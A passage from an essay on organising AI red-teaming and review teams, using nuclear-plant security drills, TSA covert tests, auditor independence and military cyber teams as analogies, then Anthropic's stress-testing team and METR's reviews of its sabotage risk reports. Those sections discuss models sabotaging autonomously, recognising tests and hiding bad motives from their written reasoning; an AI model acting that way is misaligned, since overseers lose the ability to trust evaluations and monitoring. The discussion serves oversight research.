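In May 2006, the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that NEI and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps to separate the guards from the attackers, but that nobody could guarantee complete separation or be certain that their managers' staffs never exchanged plans. The commitments were voluntary and the NRC had no power to enforce them, but the inspectors' checks appeared sufficient to detect irregularities. Investigators watched exercises at three plants and found no sign that guards knew the scenarios in advance.

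The schedule was less secure. The NRC had given NEI six months of exercise dates at a time and its own contractors three years of dates, long before they needed them. One company had tried to learn its test date as early as possible, and an employee it had lent to NEI may have passed it on. In March 2006, the manager whose job was to keep the attackers separate from the guards moved to an operations post elsewhere in Wackenhut.

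Three exercises are a small sample, and the inquiry did not compare results at the plants Wackenhut guarded with results at the others. That comparison would have been the most direct test of favouritism, but with only 30 plants in one group and 34 in the other, even failure rates of 20% and 40% could have differed by chance. The case is therefore good evidence that outside inspectors can control an attacker with a conflict of interest fairly well, but it reveals little about how much the conflict mattered.

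#### The programme up to 2026

The redesigned exercises started in November 2004, with each plant facing one at least every three years. The industry still supplied the attackers in 2026, when it managed two teams, according to a background paper by NRC staff. NEI ran one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra ran the other. Federal law requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest in the exercises. The staff named three protections: independent attackers, standard equipment for simulating gunfire, and scenarios written by the NRC. None of these applies when the NRC observes the annual exercises that plants run themselves.

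In July 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop leading security exercises at operating plants. The NRC's staff instead proposed giving plants a larger role in writing the scenarios. They also proposed running two exercises in each inspection, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The commissioners went much further towards the industry's position. In April 2026, they decided to keep one exercise per inspection for the current three-year cycle and then to observe a single exercise run by the plant (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). The staff must present a transition plan by June 2028. Security inspections after the overhaul will need about half the resources they did before, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection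 Program*.

The NRC argued that conflicts of interest would matter much less once exercises were for training rather than pass-or-fail tests. Gardner (2026), *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*, quotes this argument and Edward Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, who doubted that the new programme would comply with the law on conflicts of interest. Lyman also compared the future exercises to professional wrestling, staged by plant managers and staff while the NRC looks on, according to Habertürk's *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*.

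The NRC has a point about career interest, since people have less reason to cheat on a test they can fail without consequences. But lower stakes don't remove blind spots, and the public loses a measurement that was independent of the plants and still useful. In their own paper, the staff reported that weaknesses had become less common over the years, but that exercises still revealed some that inspectors could not readily find in security plans and other documents.

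### Leaked tests at Y-12

When POGO objected to Wackenhut, it could cite a recent example. On 26 June 2003, guards from a Wackenhut subsidiary faced four mock attacks at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them. They won all four, which made the government's site manager suspicious.

According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two guards watched simulations of all four attacks the day before they took part in the test. They denied that this had affected what they did. But the inspectors also watched the simulations, found that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way, and concluded that the results were tainted. Wackenhut, the guards' employer, had also helped to plan the tests.

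The evidence for a longer history of cheating is weaker. The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several described leaks going back to the mid-1980s. Some said guards had learned which building and wall the attackers would choose, or had disabled the sensors that registered simulated hits. The DOE Office of Inspector General found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it. Two employees accused of leaking information denied it and suggested guards had mistaken ordinary training on the most vulnerable areas for inside information.

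It is also unclear how much the June leak helped the guards. Such tests were partly meant to check the simulations, which may have underestimated them. Each test at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000, and once a test has leaked, nobody can tell whether the guards did well because their defence was strong or because they were forewarned.

A second leak in 2012 happened because the officials in charge knew too little. After a security breach at Y-12 that July, DOE headquarters sent inspectors to assess the guards. The night before a written test, an inspector found a copy of it in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) established that the questions and answers had gone to numerous guards and supervisors. All the contractor's staff denied any intent to cheat. The inspector general doubted them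 but had no direct evidence of intent.

Headquarters had sent the test to the site to have its accuracy checked. DOE officials said that federal staff at such sites often lacked the detailed knowledge to do this, so a senior security representative of the contractor reviewed a test of the contractor's own performance. The agency responsible for the site blamed the contractor for abusing its access, while the inspector general considered the lack of federal expertise a more fundamental cause. An AI developer could have the same problem if its reviewers had to ask the filter engineers whether the planned attacks made sense. Reviewers need to know enough to write a test without showing it to the people who will take it.

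### Local and headquarters testers at US airports

Perhaps the most useful comparison of insiders and outsiders comes from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), whose covert testers pose as passengers and try to get weapons or fake bombs past screeners. Since a redesign in 2016, two groups have tested screeners with the same scenarios. About 80 local teams work under the officials responsible for security at the airports, while headquarters sends teams whose members have no connection with the airports they test.

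GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) compared the two groups' results, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal 2018. At checkpoints, screeners caught a smaller share of threats in the headquarters tests in all three half-year periods, whether testers hid the item on their body or in a carry-on bag. The gap was larger than TSA's limit for trustworthy results. For checked baggage, the gap was within that limit. The detection rates are classified, so the sizes of the gaps are not public, but TSA officials said the gap had generally narrowed in the last period.

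GAO saw several ways screeners might recognise local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. A screener at another airport said staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. The local teams also bought some of the parts for their fake bombs themselves, so their tests may have been easier for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

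The results for checked baggage suggest that local testers' main problem was keeping the test secret, and that they did not judge screeners much more leniently. Screeners who examine a suitcase out of sight of its owner can't recognise the tester or notice an official standing nearby. Lenient judging would also be hard when the question is whether a fake bomb got through. This explanation is an inference, since GAO did not explain the difference.

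The comparison has other limits. The headquarters testers were screeners or supervisors from other airports, so they were independent of the airport but not of TSA, and may have shared many of its blind spots. They also visited only some of the airports where local teams worked. A contractor that repeated local tests in 2015, before the redesign, also found that screeners did worse than in the original tests, and TSA then concluded that its earlier local results had probably overstated how well screeners did.

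TSA had been sending the local detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of performance. In fiscal 2018 it began to evaluate airport security directors partly on how closely their local results matched those from headquarters. This gives directors a reason to test honestly, and headquarters needs to repeat only a sample of the tests. An AI developer could likewise have outsiders repeat some of its engineers' attacks, and judge the engineers on how well the results agree. However, a director could also make the results match by warning screeners when headquarters testers arrive. TSA notifies the director before testing begins, though one of its offices gave notice only immediately beforehand.

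Independent testers don't necessarily get flaws repaired, either. A separate TSA office, which tests the whole screening system and reports directly to the agency's leaders, had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new repair process since 2015. By September 2018, TSA had formally resolved none of them, and in some cases it took up to seven months just to decide which office should start work. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019), which is outside TSA, told Congress that its four covert tests since 2014 continued to reveal "persistent and troubling problems".

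### Auditors who also sell advice

Financial auditing offers much more data. An audit firm that designs a client's accounting system and later audits the accounts is reviewing its own work. If it sells the client other services, it also has a financial reason to keep the client happy. In 2001, US companies began to disclose how much they paid their auditors for such services, and researchers soon disagreed about how to interpret the figures.

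In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that, among roughly 3,000 companies, those that bought more non-audit services from their auditors tended to have larger unexplained accounting adjustments, a possible sign that managers were manipulating profits. In *Do Non-Audit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that this result depended on how researchers measured the adjustments. After allowing for differences in company performance, they found no systematic evidence that the services compromised auditors' independence.

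DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied more than a thousand companies in financial distress. An auditor who expects such a company to fail should say so, even though the audit firm may lose the client as a result. The researchers found no significant link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to give that warning.

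The study closest to self-review is *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* by Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004). They compared companies that had to correct their published accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. Corrections were not significantly more common where the auditor had earned more from designing financial information systems or doing internal audit work. They were less common where the auditor had earned more from tax advice, perhaps because that work taught auditors things that helped in the audit. Higher fees went with more corrections only for a miscellaneous category of services.

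These studies give little support to the idea that auditors judge a system noticeably worse because they designed it, but they could easily miss such an effect. Companies chose which services to buy, and fees are a crude measure of how much of its own work a firm reviewed. Counts of corrected accounts also omit errors that nobody found, where shared blind spots would do the most damage. Despite the limited evidence, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 prohibited audit firms from designing financial information systems for the public companies they audit, and the international code now bars firms from providing public-interest audit clients with services that might create a self-review threat.

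Stronger evidence on career interest comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to have their pollution audited each year, and normally chose and paid the auditor themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) instead randomly assigned auditors to about half of 473 factories and paid the auditors from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

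Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the pay.

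The Gujarat auditors had not built or run anything they inspected, yet most of their reports on a factory's pollution were worthless because they depended on the factory for their next contract. The invented company's attack specialists are probably under less pressure, since they have salaries and don't compete for clients. But if the company forbids them to work on the filter and still lets the head of safety set their pay, the conflict of interest over pay will remain. The evidence for that conflict is the strongest, and it is thinner for the conflict that comes from working on the filter.

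## Who decides what the team does when both jobs need it?

Whether an attack specialist spends Monday attacking the successor or repairing a filter depends on who may give the order. What happens after that depends on three other powers, which people tend to lump together with the first as "being in charge":

- Tasking authority is the right to decide what a team works on next.
- The reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's pay, promotion and long-term duties.
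- The right to see and publish findings determines who reads a review before anyone can soften it, and who may pass it on.
- The right to stop a release is the power to hold a product back because the review is unfinished or its results are bad.

### One manager with all four powers

Suppose the invented developer gives all four to the head of safety. Two weeks into the six before release, attackers find a new jailbreak, and the head of safety moves both attack specialists onto repairs for two weeks. This cuts their time for attacking the successor from 480 hours to 320. They could protest, but only to the person who decides their promotions. Their report describes the attacks they ran, and the head of safety cuts a paragraph about the ones they dropped because it reads like an excuse. The head of safety finds nothing alarming in the shortened report and lets the release go ahead.

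This can happen even if the head of safety is honest, and nobody else in management learns that the successor got a third less testing than planned.

Taking one power away from the head of safety solves only part of the problem. If the chief executive gains the right to stop the release, they still rely on a report that the head of safety edited. If the specialists report to another manager, they can protest more safely, but the head of safety can still reassign them. Sending the unedited report to the chief executive is probably the cheapest change, since it requires no extra staff. Even then, the chief executive will notice missing tests only if the report lists the attacks the team planned as well as those it ran.

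### Two managers with the same power

Suppose the head of safety and the product executive can both assign work to the safety team. On Monday, the head of safety asks a specialist to spend the week attacking the successor, and the product executive asks the same person to get a late filter ready for launch. Each manager is counting on forty hours of the specialist's time, so the company has promised eighty. The specialist can split the week or obey whoever has more influence over their career. The managers may not notice the shortage until Friday, when both jobs are half done and each manager can reasonably blame the other.

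The US military addresses this problem through unity of command, the principle that a single commander directs all the forces working towards a common purpose. *JTF C2 and Organization* (2017), a guide from the Pentagon's joint training staff (Joint Staff J7), adds that two commanders may not have the same command relationship with the same force at the same time. A unit can still have several superiors if each has a different kind of authority over it.

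| Military term | What the commander may decide | Rough equivalent at the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative control | How to organise, train and equip the unit | A specialist's line manager |
| Operational control | How to organise and employ the force, and which tasks and objectives to give it | A manager who sets the team's work for the quarter |
| Tactical control | Detailed direction of the force for an assigned mission or task | An incident leader who borrows a specialist for three days |

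Administrative control is roughly ownership of a unit, while the other two are authority to direct it. Tagita's *Scott's Guardians* describes an Air Force squadron that organises, trains and equips three teams of network defenders, then provides them to US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for operations in computer networks. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) found the same division across the command's main force, whose members belong to teams for operations and to units of their own armed service for administration.

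Military commanders still quarrel over who controls borrowed units. According to a Joint Staff J7 guide, a commander who receives tactical control (TACON) of a unit often behaves as if they owned it, while the parent command believes it can still choose the unit's missions and priorities. The guide recommends that the higher commander write down which missions the borrower may assign, what the parent may no longer decide, and where either can take a disagreement. One task force defined a "TACON (+)", under which the borrower could task and position a unit but not reorganise it.

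The guide also warns against relying on commanders getting on well, because headquarters staff rotate out every six to twelve months. At an AI developer, the head of safety and the product executive may have settled such matters informally for years, but that arrangement would end when either of them left.

### One person with two posts

An organisation can also end a dispute between two commanders by giving both posts to one person, which the military calls dual-hatting. The best-known example is the officer who leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to Axios' *How firing the NSA leader could lead to Cyber Command's split* (2025), the two have shared a leader since the command's creation in 2010 and typically need the same intelligence.

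Their interests can conflict. An attack on a foreign network may reveal that American spies were already inside it. With separate leaders, each side would have somebody to argue for it, and a superior would have to hear the dispute. A single leader of both can decide much faster, but people outside may never learn that there was a choice to make. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), the US military's doctrine on the subject, calls for assessing beforehand, wherever practicable, what intelligence such an operation might gain or lose. An AI developer could copy this with little effort. A head of safety responsible for both jobs, like OpenAI's head of preparedness, would write down what a review stands to lose before moving its staff.

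It is hard to tell how well the dual hat works. The Heritage Foundation's *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?* describes a long-running debate between people who consider a split inevitable and people who expect it to harm security or waste resources. Officials told The Record that the Trump administration had given up on a split because it would be enormously complex (*Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader as officials shelve plan*), so the arrangement's survival is only weak evidence in its favour. *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the nominee for both posts praised the arrangement to Congress, but a person in line for both posts is not a neutral judge.

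### Cyber protection teams

Cyber protection teams, which help the owners of military networks find and remove intruders, are the military units most like the invented developer's safety team. A 39-person Air Force team originally had five squads, which Tagita lists as mission protection, cyber readiness, cyber support, discover and counter-infiltration, and cyber threat emulation. The threat emulation squad imitated attackers while the other squads worked on defence, so the team did both jobs but gave them to different members.

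#### Who could task them

In the 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff divided the teams into four kinds and gave each a different commander for routine operations. In the table below, a combatant command is a headquarters, such as US European Command, responsible for a region or function.

| What the team protects | Who has operational control |
|---|---|
| Important networks outside the Department of Defense, when ordered | The commander of the Cyber National Mission Force |
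| The department's shared networks | The commander of the headquarters that defends them |
| The networks of one combatant command | That combatant commander |
| The networks of one armed service | The commander of that service's cyber component |

In a crisis, Cyber Command could send extra forces to a combatant commander. Cyber Command kept operational control of them, but the commander could receive tactical control, which covered the timing and tempo of operations. The commander could then direct the forces' work but could not keep them. DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) describes newer doctrine, so some of these assignments of control may have changed.

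The teams also had less power over a network than its owner did. Members told C4ISRNET in 2017 that no owner would give them "the keys to the kingdom", and that they had to make recommended changes through the local defenders. One team leader did not want them, because the team would eventually have to leave. The owner could therefore ignore good advice, but the teams never became responsible for the systems they examined, so they were less likely to end up reviewing their own work.

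These arrangements settled who could direct a team, but they did not protect the time of the squad that imitated attackers. Operational control includes the right to organise a force and assign its tasks, so a commander with a live intrusion could presumably put all five squads on it. Unity of command would prevent conflicting orders, but it would not stop defensive work from displacing challenge work. A company that merely appoints one boss for its safety team should expect the same problem.

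#### The Air Force redesign

In November 2020, C4ISRNET reported that an Air Force squadron was testing "cyber protection team 2.0", which replaced the five squads with two smaller elements, one for hosts (individual computers) and one for the network between them. Officials said local IT staff could do many of the old squads' jobs better, which would leave the teams freer to hunt intruders. Small standard groups would also be quicker to send out than people picked from a larger team, and could hunt in several places at once. The squadron wanted operators with several skills.

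These are good reasons if the aim is to respond to breaches, but C4ISRNET did not report who would imitate attackers after the redesign. Local IT staff seem unlikely to have taken over that job, and the Pentagon's certified red teams were already short of people. Operators with several skills may have kept imitating attackers within the new elements. But once a job has no squad of its own, a commander can't tell from the organisation chart whether anyone still does it.

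The services didn't all organise their teams the same way. An Army team that C4ISRNET described in 2017 already had two interchangeable mission elements, a headquarters section and a support element. *169th Cyber Protection Team is capable and ready* (McClanahan, 2019) describes a 38-member Maryland National Guard team that still had squads and offered both incident response and threat emulation.

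#### Protection teams as attackers

In May 2025, a protection team from the Utah National Guard attacked a simulated power plant during an exercise, according to a photo caption in *Integrating Cyber Protection Teams Into Training Exercises* (Erickson, 2025). The caption is evidence that defenders still play the attacker, but not of how often or how well they do it. DOT&E had found some years earlier that having members who can play the attacker does not make a protection team a substitute for a certified red team.

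The main exercise in Erickson's article shows how a team can keep one owner while someone else directs it. An Army Reserve team assigned to a cyber protection centre in Georgia spent two days under the operational control of a division commander, whose communications chief told it to find out how attackers had got in and recommend ways to stop them. The centre's own commander watched the team. The loan had a clear task and an end date, so the team was easy to return. But the team reported its findings to the communications chief, who was responsible for preventing future intrusions. In a real incident, someone in that role might have reasons to keep an embarrassing report quiet, so a company should send a copy to someone else.

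### Rules to write before an emergency

When one military unit has to support another, Joint Staff J7 advises their common superior to specify the support's purpose, the forces involved, how long it will last and its priority relative to other work. The superior also settles disagreements between the units. The hypothetical developer could use five rules to apply the same idea to its two attack specialists. The rules depend on an approver, a senior manager who is responsible for neither the safeguards nor the release date. A deputy fills in when the approver is unavailable.

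1. An emergency is an attack that is under way and is getting past the public model's safeguards for one of a short list of serious harms. A late filter for the new product is not an emergency.
2. The head of safety may borrow one attack specialist immediately, and must tell the approver the same day. Only the approver may lend both.
3. A loan ends after three working days unless the approver extends it, by at most two days at a time.
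4. The company owes the review every hour it borrows. Only someone who can attack the model, and did not build or repair the part under test, may work those hours.
5. The release waits until the review has had its planned hours, unless the approver signs a note listing the attacks nobody tried.

Suppose the two specialists plan to spend the last four weeks before release attacking the successor, 320 hours in total. After the first week, a jailbreak that gets dangerous answers from the public model spreads on a forum. The head of safety borrows one specialist on Monday morning and messages the approver. By Wednesday evening the engineers have repaired the filter, but variants of the jailbreak still work, so the approver extends the loan to Friday, and the review loses 40 hours. If the head of safety had instead moved both specialists until the incident was over, and that had taken two weeks,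 the review would have lost 160 hours, half its total.

Making up even 40 hours of review time is difficult. Both specialists are fully booked until the release, and the filter engineers can't stand in for them because they would be testing their own work. Unless the company hires an outsider, it has to delay the release by two and a half working days so that the two specialists can work the 40 hours between them. A promise to make up review time is therefore worth little unless the release can wait.

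The borrowed specialist has also helped repair the filter, so if the successor uses the same repair, the other specialist has to test it. This is one reason not to lend both. The reviewers also have a new jailbreak to try on the successor. They should be able to add hours to the plan for it, or they will drop other attacks to make room.

The rules would be harder to apply in a longer incident. If it lasted eight weeks, the approver could lend both specialists and postpone the release for as long as necessary. Postponing costs the company money but usually does little harm to safety, because people can't misuse an unreleased model. It could do harm if the successor resisted the jailbreak and the public model did not, because the vulnerable model would stay in use longer. In that case the approver might reasonably sign the note and release the successor with some attacks untried.

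The approver may also come under pressure to sign every time. The company could report the number of loans, extensions and signed notes to its board each quarter. If the head of safety borrows a specialist most weeks, the company has too few staff, and as in the queue model, no rule for sharing them will make up for that. Under the five rules, the head of safety could still decide the specialists' promotions and edit their report, so the company would also need to send the original report to the approver and give somebody else a say over the specialists' careers.

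### Do written rules slow the response?

A head of safety might object that attackers won't wait while managers look up who may approve what. Some evidence from cyber protection teams supports this. The Maryland team could assemble within four hours, but McClanahan reports that getting authorisation to use its skills was a major obstacle.

*Optimizing Cyber Protection Team (CPT) Operations*, by Wleklinski, Logan and colleagues, examines the formal process Cyber Command set out in 2020 for using the teams. They divided the process into 126 tasks across four organisations and calculated that it would take at least 28 days. They consider this far too slow and expect real missions to take considerably longer.

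The 28-day figure is a rough estimate, because the researchers assumed that each task takes one or two days and did not time any real missions. They describe the 126 tasks as running one after another, but that would take at least 126 days, so many of the tasks must overlap in the calculation. The total also includes the mission itself and an assessment afterwards, so it overstates the wait for a team to start work. Still, a process that needs coordination among as many as four organisations will probably be slow. The process also calls for 23 documents or other products, of which Wleklinski and colleagues consider only eight necessary.

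The best reply to the objection is that managers can reach agreement, which is the slow part, before the emergency. For defending the military's own networks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff let commanders authorise actions in advance, so that staff or software can carry them out as soon as a specified trigger occurs. Standing orders cover most initial defensive measures, but operations in foreign networks need separate approval, partly because mistakes there could have diplomatic consequences. Under the invented developer's rules, the head of safety can similarly borrow one specialist just by sending a message but has to wait for an answer before taking the other. Without any rules, the head of safety might spend the same morning arguing with the product executive about who decides.

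This reply is plausible, but response times from organisations with and without such rules would be better evidence. Wleklinski and colleagues suggest measuring how long past missions took from the trigger to the team's deployment, which would be a step in that direction.

Nobody can list every emergency in advance, so a company could let its head of safety take both specialists at once in a case the rules did not foresee. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give commanders similar freedom to depart from doctrine when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it. The head of safety would have to tell the approver by the next morning, and the release date would move back for as long as the specialists were away. Moving the date would not slow the response, because the people dealing with the incident would not have to do anything about the release.

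## How have AI developers assigned the two jobs?

AI developers publish more about who reviews a model and who approves its release than about who may reassign the reviewers. Anthropic has given an unusually full account of one review. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reorganised a team that did both jobs.

### Anthropic's two groups of challengers

Anthropic's Safeguards team builds and runs the misuse filters and, judging by its job advertisements, also employs people to attack them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, sets a goal for its staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants combined in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report. A manager can't tell whether a tester who found nothing was idle, but comparing staff with outsiders partly solves this problem.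 If outsiders keep finding jailbreaks that the staff missed, the staff did not search well enough.

A second group, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, reviews Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader called it a "second line of defense" that looks for flaws in the work of the people who run the evaluations and build the safeguards. Under the policy in force at the time, Anthropic wrote a capabilities report after new evaluations, and a safeguards report when a model's abilities required protections. Internal teams had to give feedback on both reports before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made their decision. The Stress-Testing team was responsible for this review.

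The team's other job is research, for which it builds "model organisms". These are AI models with a known form of misbehaviour, similar to the laboratory mice biologists use to study a disease. The leader gave two reasons for building them. If developers learn to write convincing arguments that a model is safe, these models can serve as test cases, because an argument that would also clear a model known to be dangerous is unreliable. If developers don't learn to do this, the models provide concrete evidence of danger that might justify a pause.

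Combining research with reviews does not give the team a dual role, because it does not run the safeguards it reviews. The combination may even help prevent reviews from being displaced, since research seldom has a fixed deadline and the team can put it aside when a report arrives. In quieter weeks, members can keep their skills up to date through research, something the Pentagon's red teams had too little time to do. But frequent reviews could leave no time for research, and people who joined to do it might quit.

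Less is public about the team's independence. Neither the talk nor the current policy identifies the manager who sets its members' pay. The policy also doesn't name the team. It requires only "comprehensive internal feedback", so Anthropic could give the work to someone else without changing the policy. For a 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic again gave the Stress-Testing team the passages it withheld from the public.

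### The 2025 pilot review, from draft to publication

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and published a report that October on its "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for a safety argument that the company's policy would require for more capable models. The exercise is good evidence about how reviewers find mistakes, but not about whether they could stop a launch, because the release of Opus 4 did not depend on the report.

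Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky wrote the report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed it for the Stress-Testing team, so nobody was credited as both an author and an internal reviewer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it externally.

Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, recalls that the work took about six months, and that the team spent most of the later part gathering information. The team talked to hundreds of people to find out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom that person would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. If the four authors and two internal reviewers had spent even half their time on it, which is a guess, the report would have taken one and a half person-years, or 30% of what the invented developer's ten people can do in six months.

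#### What the outside reviewers asked

Anthropic finished its main draft on 20 August and sent it to METR with the redactions it proposed for the public version. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team then discussed the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, and shortly afterwards received a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review. Seeing this review early probably saved duplicated effort, but it made the two reviews less independent, because METR knew the internal team's views before finishing its own assessment.

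METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability and that Anthropic had not withheld information researchers would consider essential. METR asked the company to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It then requested more detail on five subjects, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring and whether any employee had reported a breach of the rules.

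METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is weak evidence, but the method takes few resources and would be hard for a manager to control.

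#### The correction

The most important correction concerned the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. Reviewers use this text as evidence of what a model is trying to do, but it is less reliable if training has discouraged the model from writing certain things down. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such pressure in training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it further and found that it might not have been negligible. Parts of the report were then revised.

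Anthropic (2025) attributed this to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions. It also acknowledged that working with METR had sped up changes to its training practices. The Stress-Testing team worked at the company and had access to the same unredacted report, yet the mistake remained until an outsider asked. Inside knowledge usually makes a reviewer better, but it helps less when everyone inside shares a false belief. METR could help expose the mistake without understanding the training better than Anthropic did, because it only needed somebody to check an answer before relying on it.

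This single example may make the internal team look worse than it was, because people outside the company are unlikely to hear about mistakes that internal reviewers catch early.

#### What the reviewers disputed

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR called an issue significant if it cast meaningful doubt on one of the report's claims without affecting its main conclusion. The totals give only a rough idea of how much Anthropic fixed, because some issues in the final version were new and Anthropic also dealt with others that METR had raised in conversation.

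Two of the three remaining significant issues were about overconfidence. METR doubted that a model with bad motives would necessarily reveal them in its written reasoning, and thought that Opus 4 might recognise tests more easily than the authors assumed. The third was that the authors had not made clear how they judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. METR still agreed that the risk was low.

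One of the minor issues METR raised concerned two exercises in which auditors had caught deliberately misaligned models. The authors cited these as evidence that Anthropic's audits work. METR thought they might be overstating this evidence, because the misbehaviour in those models was broad and easy to trigger. The Stress-Testing team specialises in building such models, so its members would have found it harder than METR to judge impartially how much the exercises proved, even if they had no part in these two.

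The Stress-Testing team checked the report's facts and analysed many of the results for itself. According to Bowman, it disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues say that both groups of reviewers raised doubts about parts of the argument and evidence.

#### What Anthropic published unresolved

The authors finished the report on 26 October and published it two days later with both reviews. They did not agree with every concern, and thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. They published anyway because the subject was timely and consensus might take a long time.

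Publishing the reviews this way protects reviewers better than a negotiated text would, because no manager can quietly cut an awkward paragraph. The critics wrote under their own names, and readers could compare the two sides. Anthropic had the right to check METR's review for confidential information before publication, but METR reports that Anthropic made no changes. METR considered the redactions in the main report justified, and at METR's suggestion Anthropic added a description of some of the evidence it had withheld.

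The exercise also produced protective work. Bowman mentions a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter for two or three of the report's nine routes to catastrophe. The report also lists monitoring and auditing projects that would reduce the risk further. A company that starts such a review should expect to need engineers for repairs soon afterwards.

It was a fairly easy case, though. Opus 4 had limited abilities and had been in public use for months, and everyone agreed on the conclusion. It is unclear what Anthropic would have done if the Stress-Testing team had called the risk unacceptable.

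### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic repeated the process for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again saw a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR agreed the risk was very low but had two major objections. It thought the model's ability to recognise tests weakened the results, much as it had argued about Opus 4. It also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, because Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees.

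METR also admitted that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Using this evidence was sensible, but nobody reviewing the model before its release would have had it.

#### Who decides, and when

Later that month Anthropic rewrote its policy. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all the models in public use and some internal ones. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, internal experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read both, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company.

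Passing on the reviewers' criticism is a useful protection, because the two executives can overrule the reviewers but can't keep the criticism from the board. But the board and the Trust usually find out after the decision. They have to approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create.

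These reports do not accompany every release. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis, but the policy does not expressly require the same internal criticism for it. The most thorough review may therefore take place months before or after a launch. This gives reviewers more time but makes their objections less likely to delay a particular model.

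Anthropic had already relaxed its timetable for a similar reason in October 2024, when it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. A strict schedule of other reviews, like urgent protective work, can evidently crowd out a careful review.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has something like a dual role at the top of the company, overseeing how the policy is carried out, including whether it has enough resources, and also approving releases. An officer who had given the safeguards too few staff would later have to judge whether those safeguards were good enough. Anthropic limits this danger by having the chief executive share the decision and by letting staff report breaches of the policy to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer.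 At least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the officer.

#### Who sees the full report

Until July 2026, Anthropic required itself to share the unredacted risk report with all staff with regular security clearance. It now has to share it with at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because the company has grown and because some of the information important to the assessment is highly sensitive.

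Two hundred readers are still far more than any review team would have. But the policy relies on them to object if the public version leaves out too much, and it does not specify how Anthropic chooses them. If most of them worked on the safeguards or the model, they would be judging a report on their own work, and the company would lose some of the benefit of having so many readers.

#### When outsiders must review it

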